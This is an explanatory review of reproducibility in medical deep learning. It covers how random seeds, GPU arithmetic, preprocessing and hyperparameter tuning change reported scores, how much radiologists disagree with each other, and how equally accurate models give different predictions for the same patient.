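# Reproducibility of deep learning in medical imaging and clinical prediction

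## Kinds of reproducibility and how a medical prediction model is built and tested

In deep learning, a computer fits a neural network to a collection of examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. Medical researchers use deep learning to read images, for example to find a tumour on a scan and trace its edge, and to estimate from clinical records how likely a patient is to die or fall ill. They usually report the network's performance as a score on patients for whom they already know the correct answers. Reproducibility concerns whether someone who repeats the work gets the same score or reaches the same conclusion.

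Training the same model again can give different results, even when nobody has made a mistake. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) compared three configurations of a network that outlines breast tumours. It reported that a new loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) improved specificity, the share of negatives that a model correctly leaves unmarked. The researchers ran each configuration once, all with the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Another seed would have produced a different network and different scores. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement they measured may therefore differ from what the method achieves on average, and they recommend repeating all three configurations with at least five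 seeds. Until someone does, a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new loss and how much from the seed.

### What counts as repeating a result

McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, held that a fully reproducible study must have technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. For the breast study, technical replicability means that rerunning the code on the same images with the same seed gives exactly the published figures. Statistical replicability means that new seeds, or images of other patients from the same clinics, give similar figures. Conceptual replicability requires only that the new loss still beats the old one when, for example, a team in another country repeats the study with different ultrasound machines.

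Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022) use the same scheme with slightly different definitions in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*. Their "exact" reproducibility means obtaining results identical to those in a published paper. This requires the original data and code, a record of which patients were in which group, the random seeds, the software versions and the same model of graphics processor. Success shows that the results follow from the data and code, but not that they are correct, since a faulty test can be repeated as exactly as a sound one. Some critics have therefore called it a waste of effort, useful only for catching rare cases of fraud. Colliot and colleagues disagree, arguing that honest errors are much more common than fraud and that shared code and data let other people find them.

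A result is statistically reproducible if repeating the study under equivalent conditions gives compatible results. The repetition uses the same method with new random seeds, a new split of the data, or another sample from the same population. It typically succeeds if its result falls within the original's error margin. If the original paper reports no error margin, researchers repeating the study have no range to compare their result with.

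Conceptual reproducibility depends on how the researchers worded their claim. Colliot and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that outlines brain tumours with a Dice score (a measure of overlap, explained below) of 0.9 ± 0.02 on MRI scans taken at 3 tesla with minimal artifacts. A poor result on 3-tesla scans from another hospital would count against that claim, but a poor result on 1.5-tesla scans would not, because the claim covers only 3-tesla scans.

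Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this last kind matters. Colliot and colleagues call it the ultimate goal and say it turns findings into knowledge. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, argue that it may be ambiguous and sometimes unnecessary, since a model can be valuable while working only for a particular group of patients. The disagreement shrinks when a paper states which patients its model is meant for. A model for one hospital's patients needs to work on that hospital's future patients, and on other patients only if its developers claim that it does.

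Colliot and colleagues add measurement reproducibility, which is how much a measurement, such as the volume of an organ, varies between two scans of the same person. This is what radiologists most often mean by "reproducibility".

Researchers use the terms for reproducibility inconsistently. Wu and colleagues report that the Association for Computing Machinery defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same results with the same experimental setup. Renard, Guedria and colleagues (2020), in *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation*, follow the US National Academies, whose definition requires the same data, steps and conditions but not a different team. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that statistical replicability might correspond to what others call repeatability. Some authors have swapped the meanings of "reproducibility"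 and "replicability". Colliot and colleagues take the simplest approach, treating the two nouns as synonyms and using adjectives to distinguish the different kinds.

### From patients to a trained model

In one imaginary project, a hospital wants software that outlines liver tumours on CT scans. In another, a hospital wants to estimate, on the day of admission, each patient's probability of dying within 30 days. Both projects follow much the same development pipeline, which is the sequence of steps from raw records to finished software.

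The developers first choose the patients and collect a reference answer for each. For the scans, the answer is a mask, an outline drawn by hand by a radiologist. For the admissions, it is whether the patient was alive on day 30. The developers then preprocess the data. They convert scans from different machines to a common resolution and brightness scale. For hospital records, they decide which admissions to include, what to do about a missing blood test and how to turn a diagnosis into a number. Wu and colleagues describe research teams that report different performance on identical tasks and datasets because they process health records differently.

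Then the developers divide the patients into three sets. The network learns from the training set. The developers use the tuning set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end and use it only to measure performance. Academic papers usually call the tuning set the "validation set". Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, note that regulatory science prefers "tuning" because it makes clear that the final score should not come from those patients. When there are few patients, developers often use cross-validation, in which they train on most of the data, test on the rest, and repeat with a different part held out each time.

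The developers also choose an architecture, meaning the number, kind and arrangement of the network's layers. U-Net, a common choice for outlining tumours, condenses the image to capture its general context and then restores the fine detail. The developers set the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how much the computer corrects the weights at each step.

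Training starts from random weights. The computer takes a few scans, compares the network's outlines with the radiologist's, calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It then repeats these steps with the next few scans. It often adds randomly rotated or flipped copies of the images because there are few real ones. Training works the same way for the mortality model, except that the inputs are ages, diagnoses and laboratory values, and the output is a number between 0 and 1. The developers repeat the process with several hyperparameter settings and keep the version that does best on the tuning set.

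The learning procedure produces a trained model, which is a fixed set of weights that a hospital could install. Running the same procedure with another random seed, or on another sample of patients, produces another trained model with somewhat different predictions.

Scoring the tumour model means comparing two outlines. The Dice score is twice the area (or volume) that they share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

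Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of image points inside both outlines, FP the number inside only the model's, and FN the number inside only the radiologist's. If each outline covers 1,000 points and they share 800, the Dice score is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.8. The formula leaves out the healthy points outside both outlines, which suits the task because their number depends mostly on how much of the body the scan covers.

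The mortality model needs other measures. Accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. If 10 patients in 1,000 die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 99% accurate. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the predicted risks are accurate, halving them all makes every risk too low but leaves the AUC unchanged. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed death rates. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 0.2, about 20 in 100 should die. However, a model that assigns the average death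 rate to everyone is also well calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Uncertainty about a model, a learning procedure and a patient

Suppose the mortality model has an accuracy of 80% on 100 test patients. How much to trust that figure depends on what one wants to know, and Varoquaux and Colliot complain that researchers often conflate the different questions.

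A hospital about to install the model needs to know how well this one set of weights performs. The seed and training patients are already fixed, but the score still depends on which patients were chosen for the test set. A confidence interval expresses how much the score would vary from one test set to another. By Varoquaux and Colliot's calculation, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score within about 8 percentage points of it on 100 patients, and within about 2.5 points on 1,000. This holds for patients like those in the test set. Whether the model works on a different population has to be checked by external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from another place or period.

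A researcher who wants to know whether a new method is better than an old one is comparing learning procedures. The comparison has to account for the test patients, the training sample, the random seed and chance in tuning, all of which would change if another team applied the method. Fixing the seed hides the variation between seeds, but the choice of seed is arbitrary. Researchers can see how much results vary only by training repeatedly.

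Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A test on 10,000 patients gives a precise estimate of one network's performance but doesn't show how a network trained with another seed would have performed. Scoring twenty training runs on the same 60 patients shows the effect of the seed, but anything unusual about those patients affects all twenty scores. In the breast ultrasound study, a larger test set would not have reduced the doubt about the seed. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) consider both questions important but address only trained models, because those are what reach patients.

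They also point out that each patient's scan has its own Dice score, which the developers average, whereas accuracy and AUC exist only for a group. Testing more patients makes the average Dice more certain but does not make the individual scores more alike, so a precisely known average of 0.8 can still include patients whose tumours the model missed completely.

A doctor also needs to know how reliable a model's risk estimate is for an individual patient. CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a risk of 0.59 of death or severe disability within six months. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, use it as an example because it also reports a 95% interval, from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval reflects how much this patient's estimate would have varied if the developers had built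 the model on a different sample of the same size. The patient is at high risk throughout that range. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 would have given the doctor good reason to doubt that the model could help. Riley and colleagues show with simulated data that intervals can span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 when the development sample is small. Good average performance does not rule out such uncertainty. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* illustrates, for deep vein thrombosis, how models with similar performance can give the same person very different risks.

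More data can narrow such an interval, but even a perfect estimate of risk would leave some uncertainty about each patient's outcome. Of 100 patients with a true five-year risk of death of 0.3, about 30 will die within five years, but we can't tell which ones from their risk alone. *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from limited data or a flawed model and "aleatoric" for variation that no additional data would remove.

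### Why medicine is a hard case

Medical datasets are small. Computer vision researchers can train on millions of photographs, while *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) cites a list of "large" open medical imaging datasets that range from 267 to 65,000 subjects. Most studies use far fewer subjects. A meta-analysis cited by André and colleagues found that segmentation (outlining) papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical image computing had a median sample size of 62, and a quarter of the papers had samples of 25 or fewer.

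The number of images can overstate how much information a dataset contains. One CT scan consists of many slices, and one patient may have several scans. Slices of the same liver resemble each other, so 5,000 slices from 50 patients carry much less information than images from 5,000 patients would. Developers also have to keep all the images of one patient in the same group, because otherwise the network can score well on the test by recognising patients whose images it has already processed.

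Privacy law and patient confidentiality prevent researchers from sharing much of the data, so others cannot exactly reproduce the studies that use it. In 2019, McDermott and colleagues reviewed the literature by hand and found that about 51% of papers on machine learning for health used public datasets, compared with more than 90% in computer vision and in language processing. Wu and colleagues searched papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of well-known public datasets and estimated that private data made up roughly 65–75% of use in every year. However, the search missed some public data. It found public datasets in a third of the 30 papers that they also checked by hand, when half had used them. That half is fairly close to McDermott and colleagues' figure, which suggests that the use of public data has not changed much.

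The reference answer is seldom in dispute when it is death within 30 days, but the edge of a tumour is a matter of judgement. In *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for outlining liver lesions on CT, two radiologists agreed with each other at a Dice score of 0.742 on scans taken with contrast dye injected into a vein and at only 0.574 on scans without contrast. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives a zero to any lesion that only one radiologist marked. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, two radiologists outlined pancreatic tumours on 30 CT scans and also agreed at 0.742. They mostly differed by small distances, and scored 0.923 on a measure that ignores boundary differences of up to 5 millimetres. Radiologists also differ from their own earlier outlines. When one repeated 30 scans after three weeks, the two attempts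 agreed at a Dice score of 0.838.

Small differences between outlines reduce agreement more for small tumours, because a thin strip along the edge makes up a larger share of the tumour. In *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma*, agreement between two observers averaged 0.777 for tumours under 5 cubic centimetres and 0.902 for those over 50, though only 18 of the 42 patients fell into these two groups. Occasionally, experts outline entirely different areas. Among 2,394 images of skin lesions with more than one outline, *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) found 818 with an average agreement above 0.90 and 23 with no overlap at all.

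Most benchmarks do not show any of this. *CytoCrowd* (2026) describes how their makers often merge several experts' outlines into a single "ground truth", which removes the disagreement from the data. Software can match a reference more closely than experts match each other, although *TriALS* treats the agreement between its radiologists as an upper bound. In *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities*, a network scored 0.82 against the reference for the core of brain tumours, while the human raters scored 0.78 against each other. Presumably the network had learned the habits of whoever made the reference, so its higher score does not show that it was better at finding tumours.

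When two radiologists' outlines agree at 0.74, one model's lead of 0.01 over another may depend on which radiologist drew the test outlines. Adding test patients does not help with this. Varoquaux and Colliot warn that the usual confidence intervals are calculated as if the labels were correct.

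## Variation between training runs and between development choices

Scores would vary even if radiologists agreed on every outline, because training is partly random and developers make different choices. In 2020 Renard and colleagues sorted the causes of variation in networks that outline structures in medical images into five groups: the dataset, the optimisation that adjusts the weights, the hyperparameters, the architecture, and the software and hardware. They knew of only one paper, from a conference, that had measured the effect of random optimisation on such networks, and of none on the effect of the software library. The conference paper reported that repeated training runs differed, but not significantly. Researchers have since measured several of these effects, and some are as large as the improvements that papers claim for new methods.

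Part of the variation is due to chance, because training starts from random weights. The rest comes from decisions, such as whether to crop an image, that another competent team might have made differently. Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on these decisions, which are the same in every repeat.

### Chance during training

Training is like walking through a landscape in which height is the network's error and each weight is a direction. The computer starts at a random point and keeps stepping downhill. The landscape has many valleys, so a different start can lead to a different network. Renard and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that almost all the valleys are about equally deep, although it dealt only with classification and ignored the convolutional layers that image networks rely on. Even if two valleys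 are equally deep, depth measures error on the training patients, so the two networks can perform differently on new patients.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, measured how random starts affect networks that recognise 12 heart rhythms in electrocardiograms. Across 20 random starts, the average AUC was 0.953, with a standard deviation of 0.010 and a range of 0.926 to 0.967. The AUC varied much more for rare rhythms. For one group of arrhythmias with only 14 examples in the test set, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.969.

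The order of the data matters because each weight update changes the effect of the next. When Shkolnikov fixed the starting weights and changed only the order, the standard deviation was 0.005.

Augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, introduces variation through both developers' choices and chance. According to Renard and colleagues, developers do not agree on which alterations to use, and they generally choose the angle of a rotation or the size of a shift at random. Dropout adds more randomness by switching off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. A single seed often controls all of these sources of randomness, in which case a study that changes the seed measures their combined effect.

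Some training runs fail outright. In one of Shkolnikov's set-ups, which gave rare rhythms extra weight, two of the 20 random starts ended with an AUC below 0.67. Shkolnikov reports an average of 0.954 for this set-up, but that covers only the other 18 runs. The average is a fair guide to the networks that a hospital might receive, because a developer would notice such a failure and start again. However, failing one time in ten is a weakness of the learning procedure, and the average leaves it out.

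### Rounding, parallel hardware and software

Training runs that use the same seed can still give different results. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

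Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Developers usually train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Some GPU operations add results to a running total in whatever order the calculations finish, which can change from one run to the next. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (Ravi, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main obstacles to repeating a result. Two runs may at first differ only in the last digit of one weight, but that digit slightly changes the next correction, and the difference between the networks grows over thousands of steps.

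Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, isolated the effect of variation in GPU arithmetic on networks that classify findings on mammograms as benign or malignant. They trained the networks ten times with each combination of five seeds and two optimisers (rules for turning errors into weight corrections), so only the GPU's arithmetic could differ between runs of the same combination. The standard deviation of the AUC ranged from 0.004 to 0.016 across combinations, and runs with the same seed differed by as much as 4.77%.

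With stochastic gradient descent, one of the optimisers, the averages for the five seeds were within about 0.01 of each other, so fixing the seed removed little of the variation. The networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, which presumably reduced the seed's effect.

A seed may also control less than developers think. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, repeated a training run with the same seed for a network that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. The Dice score changed by 0.004 on the tuning set and by up to 0.013 on images from other institutions. The seed controlled the main program but not the parallel processes that prepared the augmented images, and the researchers had not set the GPU to use repeatable operations. They decided not to interpret any difference below 0.013 between two single runs. This rule is sensible, but they acknowledge that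 they repeated only one configuration. Other configurations might vary more.

Changing the software can have the same effect as changing the seed. Ravi and colleagues describe a team that could not reproduce a simple network's performance after moving it between the deep learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, although the data and seed were the same. Libraries generate random numbers differently, so a seed of 42 can produce different starting weights in TensorFlow and PyTorch.

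Training on different hardware sometimes changes a model's results. Zhai, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss*, repeated some of their training on another model of GPU. The Dice scores of their U-Nets matched the originals to four decimal places. The scores of a second architecture, CE-Net, shifted slightly because the software used a different method of calculation for some CE-Net layers on the new GPU.

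### Seeds and claimed improvements

Zhai and colleagues' study also shows how a single run can mislead. They designed a loss that accounts for the curvature of the predicted outline and compared it with an older "elastica" loss that penalises curvature differently. They first trained each network once, then retrained with five seeds, keeping the same training and test images.

| Images and network | Measure | One run: curvature / elastica | Five seeds: curvature / elastica |
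|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen MRI, U-Net | Dice score (higher is better) | 0.835 / 0.830 | 0.823 ± 0.008 / 0.807 ± 0.023 |
| Spleen MRI, CE-Net | Average boundary error, mm | 1.90 / 3.74 | 5.20 ± 2.48 / 5.07 ± 0.40 |
| Skin lesions, CE-Net | Boundary error exceeded at only 5% of points, mm | 7.08 / 10.44 | 11.8 ± 1.6 / 11.5 ± 2.4 |

In the single runs with CE-Net, the new loss appeared to halve the average boundary error on the spleen. That advantage disappeared over five seeds. The Dice score on the spleen was still 0.016 higher with the new loss, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Zhai and colleagues do not claim that their loss is better on average.

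They claim that it makes training more stable, citing standard deviations for the U-Net of 0.008 with the new loss and 0.023 with the old one. The evidence is weak, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is 0.005 to 0.023 for the new loss and 0.014 to 0.066 for the old one. These intervals overlap, and the standard test for a difference between two variances falls just short of significance. In the other three settings they repeated, the Dice scores of the two losses varied by more similar amounts, and in two of them the new loss varied slightly more.

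Seeds affect calibration as well as accuracy. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) adapted vision-language models to medical images, using three seeds for each model and the same division of the data. These models learn from images paired with text and can classify an image by matching it to short descriptions. The researchers measured the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, the gap averaged 3.9 percentage points for BioMedCLIP and 6.7 for MedCLIP, two models trained on medical images. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but one run of MedCLIP could clearly give a misleading impression of its calibration.

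Sharifdeen and colleagues also compared seven wordings of the starting text for the adaptation. Calibration was most consistent across datasets with the plain phrase "a photo of a", and much less consistent with a deliberately noisy wording. Some wordings worked well on one dataset and badly on another. The comparison doesn't show how often changing the wording changes the answer for the same patient.

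Language models that write out their answers can give different answers to the same input even after training has ended, because they usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. A doctor who submits the same record twice may therefore get two different risk estimates. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely word, but when two words are almost tied, rounding differences on parallel hardware can still change which one it picks. Rewording the question can also change the answer, so researchers need to repeat the identical question several times and then try several wordings to measure the two effects separately.

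### Decisions in the development pipeline

The effect of preprocessing depends on the data and on the developers' goals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) trained six models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on four public datasets of photographs of the back of the eye. They used the images unaltered, cropped to the area around the optic nerve, corrected for uneven lighting, or both cropped and corrected. With five random seeds, this made 480 combinations.

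Unaltered images gave the best average AUC when the training and test images came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, cropping gave the best accuracy and correcting the lighting gave the best Matthews correlation coefficient (which accounts for true and false positives and negatives), so a team could defend any of these three choices.

Alhasson and colleagues call the variation between seeds "non-negligible", but they also divided the patients differently for each seed, so the variation combines chance in training with differences between test sets. The smallest dataset had only 21 test images, so a single image changes the accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

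Over five seeds, Alhasson and colleagues' model averaged 94% accuracy on one dataset and 85% on another. Earlier researchers had reported about 99% on both with a similar model. Alhasson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their stricter testing, which is plausible, but the two models were not identical.

Developers face a similar decision in radiomics, where software computes hundreds of numerical features from an outlined tumour. Many discard features that change when someone repeats the measurement. Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, tested this practice on four datasets with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Discarding these features improved results on only one dataset. On another, the discarded features predicted better than the ones kept. Demircioğlu could not explain the difference and makes no general recommendation.

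Renard and colleagues write that developers can use an established architecture such as U-Net, build their own, or have a computer search for one. They cite a search that tried 20,000 architectures in four days on 500 GPUs, which few hospital research groups could afford. The choice of architecture can change which option looks best for other parts of the model's development, such as the loss function. In Zhai and colleagues' single runs on the spleen, their curvature loss had the highest Dice score of five losses with U-Net, but a standard loss based on the Dice score did better than it with CE-Net.

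Changing a hyperparameter can affect results more than changing the seed. The curvature loss has one hyperparameter, the weight given to curvature. When Zhai and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.001, the Dice score of CE-Net on the spleen rose from 0.780 to 0.822, an increase of about three times the standard deviation between seeds. At 0.005, the network marked nothing in any of the 25 test images.

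Developers search for good hyperparameter values by trying every combination from a list (grid search), by trying random combinations, or by letting software choose each new trial from the results so far (Bayesian optimisation). The values they end up with can depend on the method and on the number of trials.

If developers tune one method more than another, a comparison can show a difference that comes from the tuning rather than the methods. Kutlusan and Li compared two ways of adapting a large pretrained network to medical images. One retrains all of the network's weights, and the other, LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights. In an early experiment, they used one learning rate throughout the network and stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, and full retraining looked clearly worse. When they gave full retraining a more suitable training schedule, the two methods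 differed by no more than 0.013 in Dice score on any of the five sets of polyp images. If they had published the early experiment, readers would have blamed the method for a poor choice of settings. Kutlusan and Li cite earlier work which found that many methods said to outperform U-Net had been compared with a poorly configured U-Net.

Extra tuning would give a method an advantage even if it found no better settings. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores on the tuning set vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.019 above the true value on average, while a rival method tried with only one setting will have no such increase. If the increase came from the particular patients in the tuning set, it disappears on a separate test set. If it came from a seed that happened to produce a good network, and the developers keep that network,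 part of the advantage is real, but another team that repeats the procedure with a new seed should not expect it.

### What averaging over seeds can do

Suppose that a model's Dice score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the choice of test patients adds an error of 0.015. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the average of n runs on the same test patients, the total error is

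√(0.02²/n + 0.015²)

The total error is 0.025 for one run, about 0.0175 for five runs and about 0.0157 for twenty. More runs cannot bring it below 0.015, because every run is tested on the same patients. Four times as many test patients would halve the error from patient sampling to 0.0075, and the total error for five runs would then be about 0.012. In this example, a team that has already trained five times would reduce the total error more by adding test patients than by training with more seeds.

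The average helps only if the researchers include every run. If they report only the best of five seeds, the result will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, which is 0.023 here.

### Bit-identical training

Some developers try to remove the randomness. Shkolnikov replaced the random starting weights with fixed mathematical patterns, such as cosine waves, and ordered the training data with a formula. Shkolnikov also used a custom version of one GPU operation that adds numbers in a fixed order. Two runs on the same hardware produced networks identical to the last bit, which Shkolnikov confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

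Repeatable training lets an auditor check that a network came from the stated code and data. With it, a developer who changes one line of code knows that any difference in the result came from that line. The added training time is moderate. In Eryılmaz and colleagues' slowest case, a repeatable run took 364 minutes, compared with an average of 304 for ordinary runs. Shkolnikov's custom operation added only about 1% to the training time of one network.

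A result that repeats exactly may still be unusual. Shkolnikov's fully repeatable network had an AUC of 0.966 on the standard test set, but averaged 0.941 (standard deviation 0.031) when trained and tested on three different divisions of the data. Shkolnikov had also tried about 140 configurations on the standard test set during development, which tends to inflate the best result there, and recommends the averages as more representative. Choosing a formula is no less arbitrary than choosing a seed, because a different formula for ordering the data would have produced a different network that was just as repeatable and perhaps worse.

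Zhai and colleagues' U-Net scored 0.8348 on the spleen with seed 42 on both GPUs, but its average over five seeds was 0.823. Someone who repeated only the original run would have confirmed a score higher than the method usually achieves.

Eryılmaz and colleagues made one repeatable run for each seed, treated its score as the true average, and tested whether the ordinary runs differed from it. They seem to have overlooked that this score is only one of many that the seed could have produced. With Adam, one of their two optimisers, the differences were significant for all five seeds. The repeatable run scored about 0.01 below the average of the ordinary runs for one seed and at least 0.01 above it for another. The tests show that a repeatable run can be far from average, which is a good reason not to rely on one.

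### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two learning procedures fairly, researchers need to train and test both on the same patients and tune each with the same number of trials or the same computing time, always choosing settings on the tuning set. The settings themselves can differ. Kutlusan and Li trained their U-Nets for 300 passes through the polyp images and the pretrained network for 40, because networks that start from random weights need longer. After tuning, researchers should train each method again with several new seeds and report every run, including failures, with the average and standard deviation.

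Even careful studies can tune the methods they compare unequally. Kutlusan and Li tried four learning rates for one way of adapting the pretrained network but did not search learning rates for the methods they compared it with, and they note that this favours the tuned method. Zhai and colleagues tried four or five values for their own loss on each dataset, but only the published value and one other for the elastica loss.

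The outcome of tuning depends partly on chance, so a thorough comparison would repeat the tuning for every seed. Shkolnikov quotes a study of machine learning benchmarks by Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that the choice of hyperparameters affects results "markedly", as do the sampling of the data and the starting weights. With two methods, ten settings and five seeds, repeating the tuning takes 100 training runs per dataset. Tuning each method once and then training it with the chosen setting on all five seeds takes 30, but does not measure the variation that comes from tuning.

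Detecting a small difference takes many more runs. Suppose that the true difference between Zhai and colleagues' two losses on the spleen is 0.016, as estimated from their five seeds, and that the standard deviations are 0.008 and 0.023. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 20 runs of each loss for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At roughly 25 minutes a run, that would take 17 hours on one GPU. If the true difference is 0.0045, as in the original single runs, they would need about 230 runs of each loss, which would take eight days. All of those runs would be scored on the same 25 images, which come from four people.

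## Different predictions for the same patient from equally accurate models

The scores compared so far are averages over patients, and an average can stay the same while the predictions behind it change. Suppose that two models look for a tumour in the same six patients:

| Patient | Tumour present? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
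| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 6 | No | No | No |

Each model is right about four of the six patients, finds two of the three tumours and raises one false alarm, so their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are identical. But they disagree about four of the patients, and whether patient 1 gets treatment depends on which model the hospital installed. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with equivalent average performance give different predictions for the same patient.

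When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on up to 20% of patients. They disagree on none if they make the same errors, and on 20% if they never make an error on the same patient. Retraining a model can also change its predictions without changing the AUC, if it corrects the ranking of some pairs of patients and reverses the ranking of equally many pairs that were correct.

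### Early evidence from retraining

In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) gave an early demonstration of this variation using CheXNet, a network that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays. They trained it 50 times with the same data, settings and pretrained starting weights, changing only the order of the training images. On 22,433 test X-rays, the AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and about 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.023 wide. Predictions for individual X-rays varied much more. One X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of pneumonia risk, depending on the run. Across all X-rays and findings, the gap between the highest and lowest rank averaged 43 percentile points.

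The gap between two ordinary runs would be smaller, because this figure compares the most extreme of 50 runs. Ranks also change easily when many X-rays have nearly the same low risk. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was only 0.012, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.004, so many of the shifts would probably not have affected treatment.

Ranks matter more when a hospital can help only the patients at the top of a list. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) imagined a care manager who contacts the highest-risk patients each month. They used Stanford's health records to predict emergency admissions, training each model ten times with different seeds. For diabetes admissions, the rank correlation between two runs of a neural network averaged 0.59, which means the runs ordered roughly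 21% of patient pairs differently. The figure was about 5% for logistic regression, a simpler method that converts a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. Diabetes admissions were extremely rare in these data. For admissions of all kinds, the network reversed only about 3% of pairs, and for chronic lung disease it was more consistent than logistic regression.

### Fifty networks for each task

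Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 networks for each combination of four architectures and five sets of images (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans), plus another 500 to study network size, for a total of 1,500. All the networks started from weights pretrained on photographs. Within a combination, they differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, which turns the features the network has computed into an answer.

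To measure agreement about one image, Lockfisch and colleagues calculate the probability that two networks picked at random give the same answer:

PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [M(M − 1)]

Here M is the number of networks, n_c is the number that give answer c, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If 40 of 50 networks classify a breast image as benign and 10 as malignant, PPA is 1,650 / 2,450, or 0.67. Even a 25–25 split would give 0.49, so they rescale the result:

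APPA = (PPA − PPA_min) / (1 − PPA_min)

PPA_min is the agreement when the answers are split as evenly as possible. APPA is 0 for such a split and 1 when all the networks agree. The 40–10 split has an APPA of 0.36.

Lockfisch and colleagues count an image as unstable if its APPA is below 1. By this definition, 1.2% of the blood-cell images were unstable with the ConvNeXt architecture, and 50% of the breast images were unstable with EfficientNetB2.

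The 50% includes every image on which even one of the 50 networks dissented, so the share can only rise as researchers train more networks. But two EfficientNetB2 networks picked at random agreed on 89% of the breast images, so replacing one with another would have changed only about one diagnosis in ten. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that worst-case measures can exaggerate the problem in predicting reoffending, because models that differ in many ways may still make mostly the same predictions.

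Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that independently trained networks should disagree about as often as they are wrong, if their combined predictions are well calibrated. Their own networks disagreed less often than this. On the retinal scans, the ResNet50 networks were wrong 12% of the time but disagreed on 5% of images. On the chest X-rays, they were wrong about 17% of the time and disagreed on about 3%, so a second network repeated roughly nine in ten of the first one's errors. The shared pretrained weights probably made the networks more alike, so the study may understate how much predictions would change if another team built the model from scratch.

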